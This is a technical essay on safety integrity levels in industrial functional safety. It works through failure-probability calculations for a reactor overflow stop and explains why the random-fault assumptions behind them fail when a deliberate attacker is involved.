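# Safety integrity levels and deliberate attack: random-fault assumptions in functional safety

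## What a safety stop is and what its integrity level claims

A safety stop automatically brings equipment to a safe state when its sensors detect a dangerous condition. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives the examples of emergency shutdown in chemical plants, automatic train stops on railways and guard interlocks on machines. Engineers assign each stop one of four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which limits how often the stop may fail.

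A chemical reactor that must not overflow illustrates the parts of a safety stop. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes one at Qatar University, a test installation that connects a simulated chemical process to a full plant control system. Liquid reactant flows into a vessel, turns into product while giving off heat, and flows out. A cooling fluid in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. The hazard study lists two or more deaths, lost product and contamination of the surroundings as the consequences if the liquid rises too far and the vessel overflows.

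The stop function meant to prevent this accident has three parts. A level sensor, LT-02, measures the height of the liquid. A logic solver, which is a controller reserved for safety duty, compares the reading with a limit and closes a shutdown valve, SDV-01, on the inlet pipe when the reading passes that limit. The valve is the final element, the part that physically performs the stop. On other equipment, the final element may be a breaker or a brake. All three parts must work for the stop to succeed.

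The standards call such a function a safety function or safety instrumented function, and they call the equipment that carries it out (sensors, logic solver and final elements together) a safety instrumented system, or SIS. Many people in the field, including Tantawy and colleagues, use "SIS" to mean only the logic solver. One SIS usually carries out many stop functions. For example, a second stop function on this reactor, against overheating, could use the same logic solver with its own sensor and valve.

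### Separation, demands and fail-safe design

In normal operation, a sensor tagged LT-01 feeds the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant and adjusts a control valve, CV-01, to hold the liquid at its normal height. A second loop does the same for temperature. The stop function shares none of this equipment. Tantawy and colleagues report that the process-industry standard strongly recommends complete separation of the two systems, with no common utilities such as power supplies, and that industry has adopted the principle.

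Suppose the BPCS and the logic solver shared a single sensor, and it froze at a reading of half full. The BPCS would keep admitting liquid, and the logic solver, receiving the same reading, would leave the shutdown valve open. One fault would cause the emergency and disable the protection against it.

In real plants, the separation between the BPCS and the SIS usually has one gap. Neither system has direct access to the instruments wired to the other, so many installations connect the two with a data link to exchange readings. The link runs over the control network or a dedicated serial cable, typically with an open protocol such as Modbus, and the Qatar reactor has one. Because the link is outside the path from LT-02 to SDV-01, it hardly affects the risk from worn-out hardware, but an intruder who has already taken over the BPCS might be able to use it to get into the SIS.

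A stop function does nothing visible most of the time. A demand is an occasion when it is needed. On the reactor, a demand arises when the BPCS fails and lets the level rise, or when someone leaves the valves wrongly set. Tantawy and colleagues assume one BPCS failure in ten years, which is a conventional figure. The stop may therefore go a decade without being needed and then have to work immediately. A fault that develops in the second year can stay hidden until the tenth unless someone tests for it.

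Fail-safe design reduces the number of dangerous faults. A device is fail-safe when its expected failures lead to the safe state. In a typical shutdown valve, air pressure holds the valve open against a spring, and an energised coil keeps the air in place. If the cable is cut, the power supply fails or the air line bursts, the spring closes the valve. The plant then stops unnecessarily, which engineers call a spurious trip, but the vessel does not overflow.

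This design never covers every failure. Corrosion can jam the valve open, or the sensor can stick at a normal reading. These are dangerous failures because they disable the stop, and they may give no outward sign. Closing a valve is also not always safe. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but the hazard study lists a closed coolant valve among the causes of a meltdown, an accident expected to kill ten or more people. Someone therefore has to decide the fail-safe position of each valve based on the accident in question.

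### Where the two standards came from

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical technology, issued the general standard, IEC 61508. It began as a draft numbered IEC 1508, and an International Labour Organization (ILO) encyclopaedia article on failures of safety-related systems was based on the 1993 draft. The first edition appeared in seven parts between 1998 and 2000. The second edition, IEC (2010), replaced it and is now in force. IEC circulated a draft of the third edition for voting in February 2025, and IEC (2026) still lists that edition as in development, with 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the vote.

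IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment that performs safety functions in any industry, and one of its stated aims is to help committees write standards for single sectors. IEC 61511 is the standard for the process industry, which includes refineries, chemical and pharmaceutical plants, and paper mills. IEC (2003) published the first edition, and IEC (2016) describes the second as the process-sector implementation of IEC 61508. The set of parts that IEC (2026) sells still contains the second edition, with a 2017 amendment. ISA (2018), the automation engineers' society, adopted this text word for word as a US national standard. Machinery and nuclear power have their own sector standards.

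A company that makes a logic solver for general sale builds it to IEC 61508. The chemical firm that buys it, connects it to a sensor and a valve, and is responsible for the resulting system follows IEC 61511. Independent bodies, not IEC, handle certification, and IEC disclaims responsibility for their services. IEC 61508 offers a framework and some example methods for choosing the integrity level a stop needs, but leaves the choice to whoever knows the hazard.

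### The four levels

The required level depends on how much the stop function must reduce the accident's frequency. Using the conventional calculation, which leaves out attacks on the SIS, Tantawy and colleagues estimate that without the stop function the overflow accident would occur about 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or roughly once in 9,000 years. This estimate already accounts for the protection from a dike around the reactor and from operators who close valves by hand. Their target is 10⁻⁶ a year, so the stop function has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 113.

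Engineers call this factor the risk reduction factor (RRF). Its inverse is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the stop function fails when a demand comes. An RRF of 113 corresponds to a PFD of about 0.0088, so this stop may fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, which puts it in SIL 2.

PFD suits a stop that people seldom need. IEC 61508 sets the boundary at one demand a year. Above that, and for functions that must act continuously, the standard uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Its introductory report, IEC (2005), describes a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that prevents it from running while the cover is open. If a worker opens the cover every shift, demands come far more than once a year, and a broken interlock will meet one within hours. An engineer then needs to know how often the interlock breaks, because the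 average chance of finding it broken is of little use.

| SIL | Up to one demand a year: PFD | RRF | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit of the hourly band, as an interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,140 years |
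| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,400 years |

The two scales roughly agree at the boundary between them, one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴. At the upper limit of SIL 2, a stop with a PFD of 10⁻² that faces one demand a year misses one demand in a hundred years on average, and a stop that breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour breaks about once in 114 years.

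The lowest values in the table, 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are the lowest targets that the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) allows for a single safety-related system, even one with several redundant channels. IEC set these limits because it considers them the best that fairly complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve at present, though it grants that simple systems might do better. A plant that needs more risk reduction than SIL 4 provides has to add a different safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve. At the other end of the table, a stop that needs an RRF below 10 has no SIL.

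A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function. The IEC notes that its requirements can apply to a part, such as a sensor or a software tool, but do not give that part a final SIL of its own. Calling a controller "SIL 3" can mean at most that it is good enough for use in a SIL 3 function. If that controller is wired to a neglected valve, the function may not reach even SIL 1.

### Random and systematic failure

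Two kinds of failure can defeat the reactor's stop. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a coil that burns out or a valve stem that corrodes. Nobody can predict when a particular coil will fail, but records of thousands of coils give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, software, installation or procedure, and it happens again whenever the same conditions occur. The ILO article lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an unplanned environmental condition, and wrong data entered by an operator. On the reactor, a technician might have calibrated LT-02 for a denser liquid than the one in the vessel, or a programmer might have entered a trip limit above the rim.

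Replacing a failed part with an identical one fixes a random failure but not a systematic one. A new coil fixes the fault when the old one has burnt out, but a new logic solver with the same wrong limit will let the vessel overflow just as the old one did, and so will any number of redundant copies. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

IEC (2022) explicitly includes both kinds of failure in safety integrity, but the standard treats them quite differently. IEC (2010), the part that gives calculation methods, supplies techniques for the probability of hardware failures and for hardware-related common causes, which are single causes that disable several channels together. An engineer uses methods like these to calculate the PFD of the reactor's stop, and the next section gives their formulas.

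Engineers do not usually calculate the probability of systematic failures, which IEC concedes cannot in general be quantified. IEC instead prescribes practices for specifying, reviewing, testing and documenting the design, based on industrial experience and judgement, with stricter demands at higher levels. Every SIL claim depends on the rule that, if a project has met all the requirements, its engineers may treat the target figure for the stop function as achieved, systematic failures included.

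"SIL 2" on the reactor's data sheet refers to a calculation about hardware, minimum rules on redundancy, and a record of good practice that is taken to justify using the hardware figure for the whole safety stop. This is a reasonable convention. A measured rate for design errors would be better, but nobody has one for most designs, and leaving such errors out would be worse. Still, the figure of one failure in a hundred demands depends on the assumption that careful work has made design errors rare enough to ignore beside worn coils and stuck valves.

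An attacker fits neither half of this scheme well. An attacker can block a stop that is needed or forge one that is not. IEC defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs", but if an intruder feeds the logic solver a false level reading, it still operates correctly while the vessel overflows. The same intruder may be able to raise the level through the BPCS first, and so choose when the stop is needed as well as how it fails. Forged stops fall outside the rating because a SIL counts only dangerous failures, and in a fail-safe design a cut cable is enough to cause a forged stop. This leaves open what the person responsible for a stop can still conclude from a rating of SIL 2 or SIL 3 when somebody wants to block or forge that stop, and what that person would have to add before relying on it.

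## Calculating how often a stop fails through random faults

The PFD of a stop depends on how often its parts fail without anyone noticing and how long each such failure stays hidden. Engineers estimate this rate from records of similar parts. They limit how long failures stay hidden with a proof test, in which a technician triggers the stop function or simulates a dangerous reading to check whether the stop still works.

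The calculation depends on λDU, the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which are those the device's own diagnostics miss. A modern pressure transmitter checks itself continuously and raises an alarm for many of its faults. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, gives pressure transmitters a dangerous failure rate of 1.36 per million hours. It estimates that diagnostics catch 65% of these failures, which leaves a λDU of 0.48 per million hours.

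### One channel

A channel is one complete path that can call for the stop or carry it out, such as a single sensor. Suppose it works just after a proof test and fails at a constant rate λDU. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λDU·t), which is very nearly λDU·t as long as that product is small. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line, from zero just after one test to λDU·T just before the next, where T is the proof-test interval. A demand may come at any moment in between, so the PFD is the average height of the line:

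PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λDU·t dt = λDU·T / 2

A sensor with a λDU of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about the rate of the pressure transmitter above, has a PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻³ if it is tested once a year (T = 8,760 hours). The same answer follows without calculus. At this rate the sensor has a hidden failure about once in 228 years, and the failure lasts half a year on average before a test finds it. Half a year in 228 years is one part in 457, or 2.2 × 10⁻³.

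Faults that the diagnostics catch add little if someone repairs them promptly. For the handbook's pressure transmitter, a three-day repair adds about 6 × 10⁻⁵. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and found that crews usually fixed detected faults within a few days but sometimes took several weeks. A three-week repair would add 4 × 10⁻⁴, a fifth of the figure for hidden failures.

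An imperfect proof test raises the PFD much more. If the test finds only a share of the hidden faults (the proof-test coverage), the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul, on average for half the interval between overhauls. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, include a case with 90% coverage and eight years between overhauls. For the sensor above, these values raise the PFD from 2.2 × 10⁻³ to 3.7 × 10⁻³. The 10% of faults that the yearly test misses contribute almost as much to this total as the 90% it finds.

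### Voting among several channels

A plant that needs a lower PFD can test more often or install more sensors. In a one-out-of-two arrangement (1oo2), either of two sensors can stop the equipment, so the group fails only when both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of that at time t is (λDU·t)², and its average over the test interval is

PFD(1oo2) = (λDU·T)² / 3

The pair's average PFD comes from multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities at each moment, then averaging over the test interval. Squaring the single-sensor average instead gives (λDU·T)² / 4, which is a quarter too low, because two sensors tested on the same day are both most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the interval. Brissaud and Oliveira list averaging before combining the probabilities as a common mistake in the method.

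Two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) stops the equipment when at least two of three sensors call for it. One faulty sensor can then neither shut the plant down by itself nor prevent a needed stop. The group fails once any two sensors have failed, and three different pairs could do so, which gives three times the 1oo2 figure:

PFD(2oo3) = (λDU·T)²

For the example sensor, 1oo2 gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2oo3 gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The 2oo3 figure is in the SIL 4 band and appears more than a hundred times better than that of one sensor. That is not credible, because the calculation assumes that three sensors of the same make, on the same vessel and maintained by the same crew, never fail from a shared cause.

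### Common causes

Several devices can fail for the same reason. Hauge and colleagues give the examples of one operator who miscalibrates every level transmitter on a vessel, and of a set of flame detectors mounted where sea water sprays them. Each example has a root cause (the wrong calibration, the salt water) and something that couples the devices to it (the same operator, the same location).

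Most engineers account for this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides. The model splits λDU into two parts. A fraction β of the failures strikes all channels at once, and the remaining 1 − β strike them one at a time. The shared part behaves as if the group were a single channel with the rate β·λDU, so it contributes β·λDU·T / 2 however many channels there are:

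PFD(1oo2) ≈ [(1 − β)·λDU·T]² / 3 + β·λDU·T / 2

PFD(2oo3) ≈ [(1 − β)·λDU·T]² + β·λDU·T / 2

With β at 5%, the example sensors give the following results.

| Arrangement | PFD if failures are independent | Common-cause term | PFD with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | none | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

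The common-cause term makes up about 86% of the 2oo3 result. Three sensors with voting are about 17 times better than one sensor, compared with 114 times in the independent calculation. Further sensors would barely help. A 1oo3 group, in which any one of three sensors can stop the equipment, has an independent term of only 2 × 10⁻⁸, but its PFD is still 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. With β at 5%, redundancy can improve on a single channel by at most a factor of 20.

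The simple model is crude in assuming that every common cause disables every channel. A bad batch of seals may ruin two sensors and leave the third working. That would defeat a 2oo3 group but not a 1oo3 group, so β should depend on the voting arrangement. SINTEF's calculation method, known by its Norwegian acronym, PDS, defines β as the chance that a second given channel fails together with the first, and takes the chance that a third follows those two to be one half. The failure of any of three pairs of sensors defeats a 2oo3 group, which gives 3β. This counts each triple failure three times, and counting it only once leaves 2β. The multiplier is therefore 2.0 for 2oo3, compared with 1.0 for 1oo2 and 0.5 for 1oo3. Part 6 of IEC 61508 also adjusts β for the voting arrangement, in a way that Ottermo and colleagues describe as similar.

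With this multiplier, the 2oo3 group's PFD rises from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about twice that of the 1oo2 group. The simple model gave nearly the same PFD for both groups.

### The whole stop, valve included

The sensor group alone falls in the SIL 3 band, but a SIL applies to the whole stop function. The stop fails if the sensors, the logic solver or the valve fails. As long as these three failure probabilities are small, their sum approximates the probability that the stop fails.

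The valve is usually the least reliable component. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021) gives a λDU of 2.3 per million hours, based on 1,846 shutdown valves. The failures included valves that did not close, closed too slowly or leaked once closed. One such valve, tested yearly, has a PFD of 1.0 × 10⁻². Adding the 2oo3 sensor group, which contributes about 1% of the total, brings the PFD to 1.02 × 10⁻², which is only SIL 1.

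If a second valve is fitted in the same pipe, either one can stop the flow. With the handbook's β of 8% for these valves, the pair has a PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁴, which brings the total with the sensors to just over 10⁻³, near the better end of SIL 2. Spending money on a second valve improves this stop far more than spending it on a fourth sensor. The logic solver still has to be added to the total, as does the solenoid valve that releases the air, because the handbook's figure for shutdown valves excludes it.

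The overflow stop on the Qatar University reactor has one level sensor and one valve, and it needs a PFD of at most about 0.0088. The handbook gives level transmitters a λDU of 1.9 per million hours, which is higher than for pressure transmitters. At the handbook's rates and with yearly tests, the sensor contributes 0.0083 and the valve 0.0101, for a total of 0.018, about twice the limit. Testing every five months would reduce the total to 0.0077 and leave a small margin for the logic solver. Conditions in a laboratory may well be gentler on instruments than those on a North Sea platform, so these rates could be pessimistic for this reactor. Still, the example shows that a plausible set of parts can easily miss its SIL.

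More elaborate mathematics would change these figures very little. Brissaud and Oliveira calculated the PFD of one-, two- and three-channel systems with fault trees, Markov models, Petri-net simulation and approximate equations, and got very similar results from all four. The inputs, λDU and β, are much less certain than the formulas.

### Where the failure rate comes from

In principle, a field failure rate is the number of failures divided by the hours of operation. Ottermo and colleagues counted 57 dangerous undetected failures among 542 level transmitters over 30 million hours of operation, a rate of 1.9 per million hours (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.4).

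The narrow interval applies to the average, but rates vary widely between plants. Individual facilities had rates from 1.1 to 7.2 failures per million hours, although the highest figure is based on only two failures. Rates also differed by instrument type. Displacer transmitters, which sense the level through a partly submerged body, failed at 0.7 per million hours, and nuclear transmitters, which use radiation, at 4.1. Ottermo and colleagues doubt that the devices alone explain this difference. Displacers are often used in simple storage tanks, while nuclear transmitters may be used in more difficult vessels, so the rates partly reflect where the instruments are used.

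The handbook is based on records from 54 facilities and seven operators, covering more than three billion operating hours for equipment above the waterline. Experts and plant staff read and classified about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand. Hauge (2021) reports in *New handbook* that Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, contributed much of the data and recommends the handbook for its own SIL calculations.

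Manufacturers supply the other main kind of data, usually from a part-by-part analysis of how a device can fail, and sometimes from laboratory tests or field returns. Their figures tend to leave out errors in installation, commissioning and operation, so the failure rate on a certificate is often lower than the rate observed in plants. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires failure data to be credible, traceable, documented, justified and based on field feedback from similar devices in a similar environment. Little such feedback exists for logic solvers, so the handbook relies on manufacturers' data and expert judgement.

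Field data include some of the systematic failures that the standards treat separately. If a technician mounts a valve wrongly and a test later finds it stuck, that failure is counted along with those caused by corrosion. Ottermo and colleagues include such failures deliberately, reasoning that they will also happen in future plants. This makes the PFD more realistic, but it no longer measures only random hardware failure.

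Two facilities had far more valve failures than the rest, typically because one fault kept recurring or the classification was doubtful, so the handbook counts their failures at a quarter of full weight. This is sensible for estimating a typical rate, but the resulting rate is unsuitable for a plant that resembles those two.

### Where β comes from

Very few plants have enough simultaneous failures on record to estimate their own β, so engineers usually take it from a checklist. In 1987 Humphreys proposed one that scores design, operation and environment, with a maximum β of 30%. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has 37 yes-or-no questions on matters such as the separation of channels, diversity of equipment, staff training and environmental testing. The score determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements.

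Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms of this checklist. Even designers find some questions hard to answer, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". Nobody has explained the scores. Improving a plant on one or two points usually leaves β unchanged, which makes the checklist less useful for deciding what to fix.

Hauge and colleagues set out to use counts instead of judgement. SINTEF staff and plant specialists met for three to five days at each of the six installations and went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years. They classified each failure and then looked for common-cause events, in which several devices of the same kind failed from the same root cause and the failures were discovered together, typically in the same round of tests.

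Level transmitters show how much room for interpretation remains. Among 346 of them the reviewers found 54 dangerous undetected failures. Forty-one were single failures, and the other 13 belonged to three common-cause events that had disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The study estimated β from these numbers in three ways:

- The share of all failures that belonged to a common-cause event is 13 out of 54, or 24%. This probably overstates β, because many of the transmitters that failed together did not back each other up.
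- Counting each event as if it had disabled exactly two devices gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. This understates the effect of the larger events.
- Estimating the chance that another device in the same group fails along with a given one requires a group size, which the records did not contain. With groups of nine, the size of the largest event, the answer is 18%.

The last figure depends heavily on the assumed group size, and groups of twenty would reduce it to about 7%. Nearly all of it comes from the single event with nine transmitters. Hauge and colleagues gave this method the most weight, adjusted the results by judgement and proposed 15% for all process transmitters.

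| Equipment | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook | Estimates from the field data | β proposed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitters | 6% | 13% to 24% | 15% |
| Pressure transmitters | 6% | 19% to 30% | 15% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 16% to 27% | 15% |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 10% to 24% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 36% to 52% | 20% |

Even the lowest estimates are about twice the values that designers had been using. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the data are hard to reconcile with a β of 5%. Estimates also varied widely between sites. For shutdown valves, they ranged from 5% at one site to 40% at another.

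Most of the common-cause valve failures had little to do with wear. Of the 68 valves involved, 19 closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed, and six were of a type unfit for the service. Another 11 were valves that open on failure, installed where the plant needed valves that close, and voting cannot protect a plant against ordering the wrong valve.

The 2021 edition of the handbook, which seems to be the latest, updates β on the basis of this field study. It sets β at 10% for level transmitters and 8% for shutdown valves, which is lower than the study proposed. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a pilot project in which operators share failure data in a machine-readable format so that SINTEF can update the handbook.

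For the 2oo3 pressure sensors, the simple model gives a PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at a β of 5%, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 10% and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 15%. All three lie within SIL 3, but the PFD is not known precisely enough to justify quoting any of them to two significant figures.

### What the calculation assumes

The derivation relied on five assumptions. They are reasonable for parts that fail through wear, because corrosion, heat and fatigue act on a part regardless of the test schedule, the state of the neighbouring channel or when the liquid will rise. An attacker can take all of these into account, so the next section reconsiders each assumption for deliberate attack.

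1. **Each channel fails at a constant rate.** This produced the straight line from zero to λDU·T. Real parts age, and they age in different ways. Isaksen (2022), in *Reliability data needs for functional safety analysis*, points out that valve failures from corrosion depend on elapsed time, while failures from wear depend on how often the valve moves. A constant rate is still a fair approximation if the plant replaces parts before they wear out, and across a large population of parts of mixed age.

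2. **Channels fail independently, apart from the share β.** This allowed the multiplication of one channel's probability by another's. A coil that burns out in one housing does nothing to the coil in the next, and β is there to cover heat, salt water or a careless calibration that reaches both.

3. **Demands come at times unrelated to failures.** This is why the PFD could be an average over the whole test interval. If demands always came just before a test, the single sensor would fail on 4.4 × 10⁻³ of them, twice the calculated figure. A corroding shutdown valve normally has no influence on whether the BPCS lets the level rise, and Brissaud and Oliveira put demands at between one in 10 and one in 10,000 years in practice. There are exceptions even without an attacker. At one of the Norwegian installations, ten emergency valves on the risers (the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed)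 closed properly at normal pressure but not at low pressure, and low pressure was a condition that required them to close.

4. **Proof tests reveal failures, and repairs restore the channel.** Without this, hidden time would not end at T. A seized valve stays seized until someone tries to move it, so a test that moves the valve fully will find the fault. Coverage below 100% allows for tests that miss some faults, provided that the engineer knows which faults those are. A test at normal pressure would have passed all ten riser valves.

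5. **Past data predict future failures.** Both λDU and β come from equipment that other people ran in earlier years. Steel, seals and springs will respond to salt water next year much as they did last year, and a large fleet averages out the accidents of any one site. The prediction is weaker for a single plant, as the sixfold spread in level-transmitter rates suggests, and it can shift as records accumulate: the 2013 handbook had put the λDU of level transmitters at 1.0 per million hours, about half the current figure.

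## Testing the calculation's assumptions against an attacker

The five assumptions behind the PFD suit parts that wear out, but none of them holds against an attacker. Someone who wants the Qatar University reactor to overflow can find out which controller reads the level sensor, when the crew last tested the valve and what the operators see on their screens.

### A constant failure rate

The failure rate λDU depends on a device and its surroundings, so two pressure transmitters of the same model in similar service have about the same λDU, whoever owns the plant. The rate of attacks on them depends on what the plant makes, who the firm has recently dismissed and whether someone has published a way to break in. That rate can be zero for twenty years and then jump within a week. Bishop (2015) wrote in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the likelihood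 of random events is relatively constant, while the likelihood of deliberate ones varies and is hard to quantify.

The PFD formula averages the probability that the sensor has failed, which is assumed to rise in a straight line between tests. An attacker has no reason to follow that pattern. Testing the sensor every six months instead of every year halves its PFD, but an attacker can still disable it the morning after a test.

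Worksheets that rank failures have the same weakness. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer scores each possible failure, usually from 1 to 10, for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores. A failure with scores of 10, 1 and 5 totals 50, so it ranks below a nuisance with scores of 4, 6 and 5, which totals 120. In *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) point out that the severity score remains useful to a security engineer, but the occurrence score reflects faults and has little to do with attacks. An attacker who wanted a disaster would try to cause the failure with a severity of 10, however rarely it happens by chance.

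### Independent channels

With β at 5%, the calculation for the 2oo3 sensor group treats 95% of failures as affecting one sensor at a time. But an attacker who can falsify one transmitter's reading can usually do the same to the other two if they are the same make, use the same password and are on the same network.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.01 chance of falsifying any given sensor. If attempts on three sensors were independent, the chance of falsifying at least two would be about 3 × 0.01², or 3 × 10⁻⁴. If one method works on all three, the chance is 0.01, more than thirty times higher. For failures of this kind, β is close to 1.

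Neither the checklists nor the field estimates of Hauge and colleagues reach such a value, because they cover heat, salt water and careless maintenance, which often affect only some of the devices.

An attack does not always justify a β of 1, because the right value depends on what the attacker can reach and how. The equipment list alone is therefore not enough to determine it. Someone who has to shut a small hand valve on the pipe to each of three sensors must make three visits, and a guard may intervene after the first. An intruder who can rewrite the logic solver's program does not need to visit any of the sensors.

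Some analysts exclude multiple failures on principle, applying only the single failure criterion, which requires that no failure of one component can lead to an unacceptable consequence. Langner, a firm that sells industrial security software, objects that these analysts dismiss simultaneous failures as unlikely merely because nobody has observed them. An attacker has good reason to manipulate several components together to get past a design that tolerates only one failure. This reasoning holds regardless of Langner's commercial interest.

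### Demands that come by chance

A single sensor tested once a year is out of order for 0.22% of the time. This is tolerable because a demand rarely occurs during that time, but an attacker can make the two coincide. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* discusses a related problem, designing the protocols that protect cash machines and pay-television. It compares this to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", which for a safety stop is when a demand occurs.

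According to the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, an intruder in a plant's control systems can create a hazard, make an existing hazard more frequent, or prevent the stop function from working. In the chapter's example, a reactor's contents give off heat, and an intruder can overheat the reactor by letting in more reactant. The stop function should then shut off the inflow and open vents to relieve the pressure, but the intruder can suppress the temperature readings or change the program so that it takes only some of these actions.

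An attacker can cause more accidents without touching the SIS by making demands more frequent. With one demand in ten years and a PFD of 2.2 × 10⁻³, a stop that relies on the single sensor fails to prevent an accident about once in 4,600 years. If somebody forced the level up every day, a demand would follow any hidden sensor fault within a day. Accidents would then be as frequent as those faults, about once in 228 years, which is twenty times as often with the same sensor and the same tests. This case is extreme, because operators would notice a daily trip. A more patient attacker could force a single demand just before the yearly test, when the sensor is twice as likely as average to be out of order.

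The situation is worse when the same person disables the stop and then raises the level. Access to the BPCS may be enough for both, since Tantawy and colleagues observe that going through the BPCS can be easier than attacking a well-secured SIS directly.

### Tests that reveal failures

A proof test that finds a seized valve may miss an altered program. An attacker can write logic that closes the valve during a test but ignores the same reading later, for example after a set date or when the level rises as slowly as it would in a real overflow. Proof-test coverage for such a change may be close to zero, however carefully the technician works.

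The diagnostics that run between tests can miss an attack too. *Exploring Security in PROFINET IO* (Åkerberg and Björkman, 2009) examined a network protocol that connects controllers with devices on the plant floor. It showed that an attacker could take control of those devices, and so of the machines attached to them, without any of the communicating parties detecting it. In Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026), Denrich Sananda, a consultant at the security firm Arista Cyber, complains that safety cases, the documents that set out why a plant is considered safe, rarely consider what happens when staff can no longer trust an instrument that seems to be working.

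Repair does not restore the channel either. Replacing a sensor removes a worn part, but the new one uses the same protocol and often the same settings, and the intruder may still be on the network.

The damage can therefore stay hidden indefinitely. Suppose somebody secretly disables the stop about once in 1,000 years. If the yearly test always revealed this, the stop would be out of action on average for half a year in every 1,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. If no test revealed it during a plant life of 20 years, the average would be 10 years in every 1,000, or 0.01 of the time.

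The checksum on a safety message is a diagnostic of this sort, and its error rate applies only to accidental corruption. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor and appends the remainder, called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. When noise scrambles a message completely, a 32-bit CRC matches by chance about once in 4.3 billion times (2³²). Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, state that such guarantees hold only if the errors in service fit a model of random, independent faults. A forger can write any message, perform the same division and append the correct remainder, and the message will pass the check every time. PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol for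 safety messages, adds a timer and a codename for each device (PROFINET University, *PROFIsafe Profile*), but Åkerberg showed in *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control* that an attacker could still take control of safety-critical devices that use it. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Securing Legacy Communication Networks via Authenticated Cyclic Redundancy Integrity Check*, conclude that what is missing is authentication, which requires a secret the forger does not have.

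Diagnostics do stop cruder attacks. In *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022) analysed the possible attacks on a radio link between sensors and their controller. They concluded that flooding the link, jamming it or replaying old messages drives the controller into its safe state. An attacker can use these methods to force an unneeded stop, which interrupts production, but not to block a needed one. Blocking a needed stop requires crafting valid messages or taking over a device, and they note that the usual safety analysis does not consider crafted messages. They reasoned from the protocol's specification and did not attack a working system.

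### Past data

According to Bishop, ordinary failures have a fairly static set of causes, while attackers keep inventing new methods against the same equipment. A method invented ten years after a plant commissions its stop can make the stop easier to defeat, even though no part of it has changed.

Attackers also respond to countermeasures. Replacing steel valve stems with a better alloy lowers the corrosion rate and keeps it low, but an attacker who finds one route into the logic solver closed may look for another. A compromise that passes every test also leaves no entry in the maintenance notifications from which SINTEF derives its failure rates, so a lack of entries may mean only that nobody noticed a compromise.

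### Adding the attacker to the PFD

The simplest repair to the calculation is an extra term. Call q the chance that an attacker has already disabled the stop when a demand comes. Tantawy and colleagues treat physical failure and security failure as separate ways for an SIS to fail, and the same split works for the sensor group. The group fails because of the attacker with probability q, and in the remaining 1 − q of cases it can still fail through ordinary faults:

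total PFD = q + (1 − q)·PFD ≈ PFD + q

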